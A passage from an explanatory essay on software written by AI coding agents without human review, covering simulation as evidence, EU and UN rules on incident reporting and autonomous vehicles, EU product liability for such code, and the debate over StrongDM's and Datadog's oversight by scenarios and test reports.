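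The second step is easy to skip. If the old version passes in the simulator, then a pass by the repaired version means nothing.

When an incident contradicts an assumption about the environment, Sion and April similarly add a new guarantee or an open question to the contract. Keles and colleagues use the same feedback to answer the objection that the test system itself may be wrong. Engineers use production measurements to find where the simulation differs from reality, then correct the invariants or the simulator.

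This answer works for repeated failures but not for the first one, because the new scenario is added only after a customer has paid twice. If a fault occurs once in 10 million payments, the service will run for about ten days, on average, before anyone can learn from it. Waiting for the first failure may be acceptable for a €40 charge that the company can refund, but not for a car's brakes. Near misses help because they give information before harm occurs. The payment service could count how often it repeats an instruction to the processor, and a sudden rise would be worth investigating even if every customer had paid only once.

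Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report severe security incidents and security holes that attackers are exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a company must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A team that has never read its own code may find it hard to explain a fault that quickly, although its agents could help.

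### Simulation as evidence in other fields

Engineers in older fields have for decades had to decide how far to trust simulated results. NASA first issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Under the standard, engineers who present simulated results also rate their credibility on several separate factors, including how well the simulation matched real data and how good its inputs were. A simulator like Schiaparelli's could rate well on some factors but badly on its inputs, because nobody had measured how long the saturation flag lasted.

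The newest rules are the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation combines virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads. The manufacturer also has to write a safety case, a structured argument that sets out claims about the car's safety and the evidence for them.

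Simulation counts as evidence under these rules only if the manufacturer can defend the simulator, since UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Auditors examine how the company manages safety over the whole life of the system, and the company must monitor its cars after release. According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes sense because without a fixed test, a manufacturer can't fit its code to one, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. It also leaves more to the judgement of the people who assess the safety case.

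Published reports differ on when the rules take effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, and The Straits Times gives January 2027. The two regulations may have different dates. There is no record yet of how well the rules work. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

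A payment team could use the same structure at much lower cost. Comparing the twin with the live processor would support the simulator's credibility, the 1% release would replace the road test, and someone outside the team could audit both.

### Who answers for code that nobody read

The February 2026 commentary from Stanford Law School argues that the law isn't ready for software like StrongDM's, and it identifies three gaps. If an access-management system fails because of an error that no human saw, it is unclear whether the engineers, the maker of the AI model or the company that sold the product should be liable. If a customer asks how the company built the software, buyers and auditors have no way to evaluate an honest answer about agents, replicas and satisfaction scores. And the contracts still contain disclaimers meant for software that people wrote and reviewed.

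European law now answers much of the first question. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defective product, and "manufacturer" includes a company that has someone else make the product and sells it under its own name. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. So liability doesn't depend on whether a person, an agent or nobody reviewed the code. The maker of the coding model seems less likely to be held liable, since the model helped to write the product but isn't normally part of it.

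A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Showing that its own simulator missed the defect probably won't be enough, because the standard is what anyone could have discovered. A fault that an ordinary reader would have noticed in five minutes would be especially hard to defend.

The directive also makes test records important in court. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. That evidence could include seeds, scenarios, comparisons of the twin with the live service and reports on each requirement. These records could help the company or show that it released the product with an important requirement marked "not verified".

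On contracts, the directive is blunt. A company can't use a disclaimer to limit its liability to the injured person.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including psychological injury), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Only individuals can claim, not companies. A customer who pays €40 twice has only lost money, so the directive probably doesn't help, although other laws may. StrongDM's business customers couldn't use it to recover the cost of a leak either. The Stanford commentary's example therefore falls largely outside the new law, and liability for business software still depends mostly on the contract. The directive would matter much more for agent-written code in a car or a heating system.

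It also depends on national laws, some of which aren't ready. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The Commission withdrew a separate EU proposal on liability for AI, and in October members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). In the United States, courts disagree on whether software is a product. For example, an online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another (Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026).

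The second gap, the lack of disclosure to buyers, remains almost everywhere. A court order comes after the harm, long after the buyer chose the product. The Stanford commentary describes a possible new kind of warranty, in which a company promises that its tests cover a certain range of scenarios or that its twins reach a certain level of fidelity. At the time of writing, nobody had offered one, partly because insurers had no category for such software.

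### The reply from the software factories

StrongDM replies, according to the Stanford commentary, that people now exercise oversight by designing the scenarios and watching the satisfaction scores. Keles and colleagues make the same case in more detail. At Datadog, people defined the invariants, strengthened the simulation, set the targets and approved changes to the architecture, and reviewers read the results of the checks instead of the code. Keles and colleagues compare this with bridge builders, who stopped inspecting every rivet once they could test a bridge under load. They don't call review obsolete, and they advise teams to invest in checks in proportion to the consequences of failure.

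This is a strong reply to the complaint that nobody is in charge. A person who approves a report on each requirement knows what they have accepted, perhaps better than a tired reviewer who has skimmed 2,000 lines of code. The comparison with bridges is less convincing. Engineers understand steel well enough to predict from a load test how a bridge will handle next year's traffic, but a passed software test is much weaker evidence of how the software will behave under slightly different conditions.

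The Stanford commentary's deeper worry is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because people will have lost the skill of reading code. This seems too pessimistic for failures the simulator can reproduce. An agent at Datadog replayed a seed and traced lost data to the responsible line, which people reading the code might well have missed. But the failures that reach customers are often ones the simulator could not produce. The team then has no seed to replay and has to work out from logs and unfamiliar code how the real world differed from the simulated one. StrongDM's ban on human review leaves its engineers with little practice at this. A team could keep some of that skill by having people regularly read the code where mistakes can't be reversed, such as data migrations and access rules.
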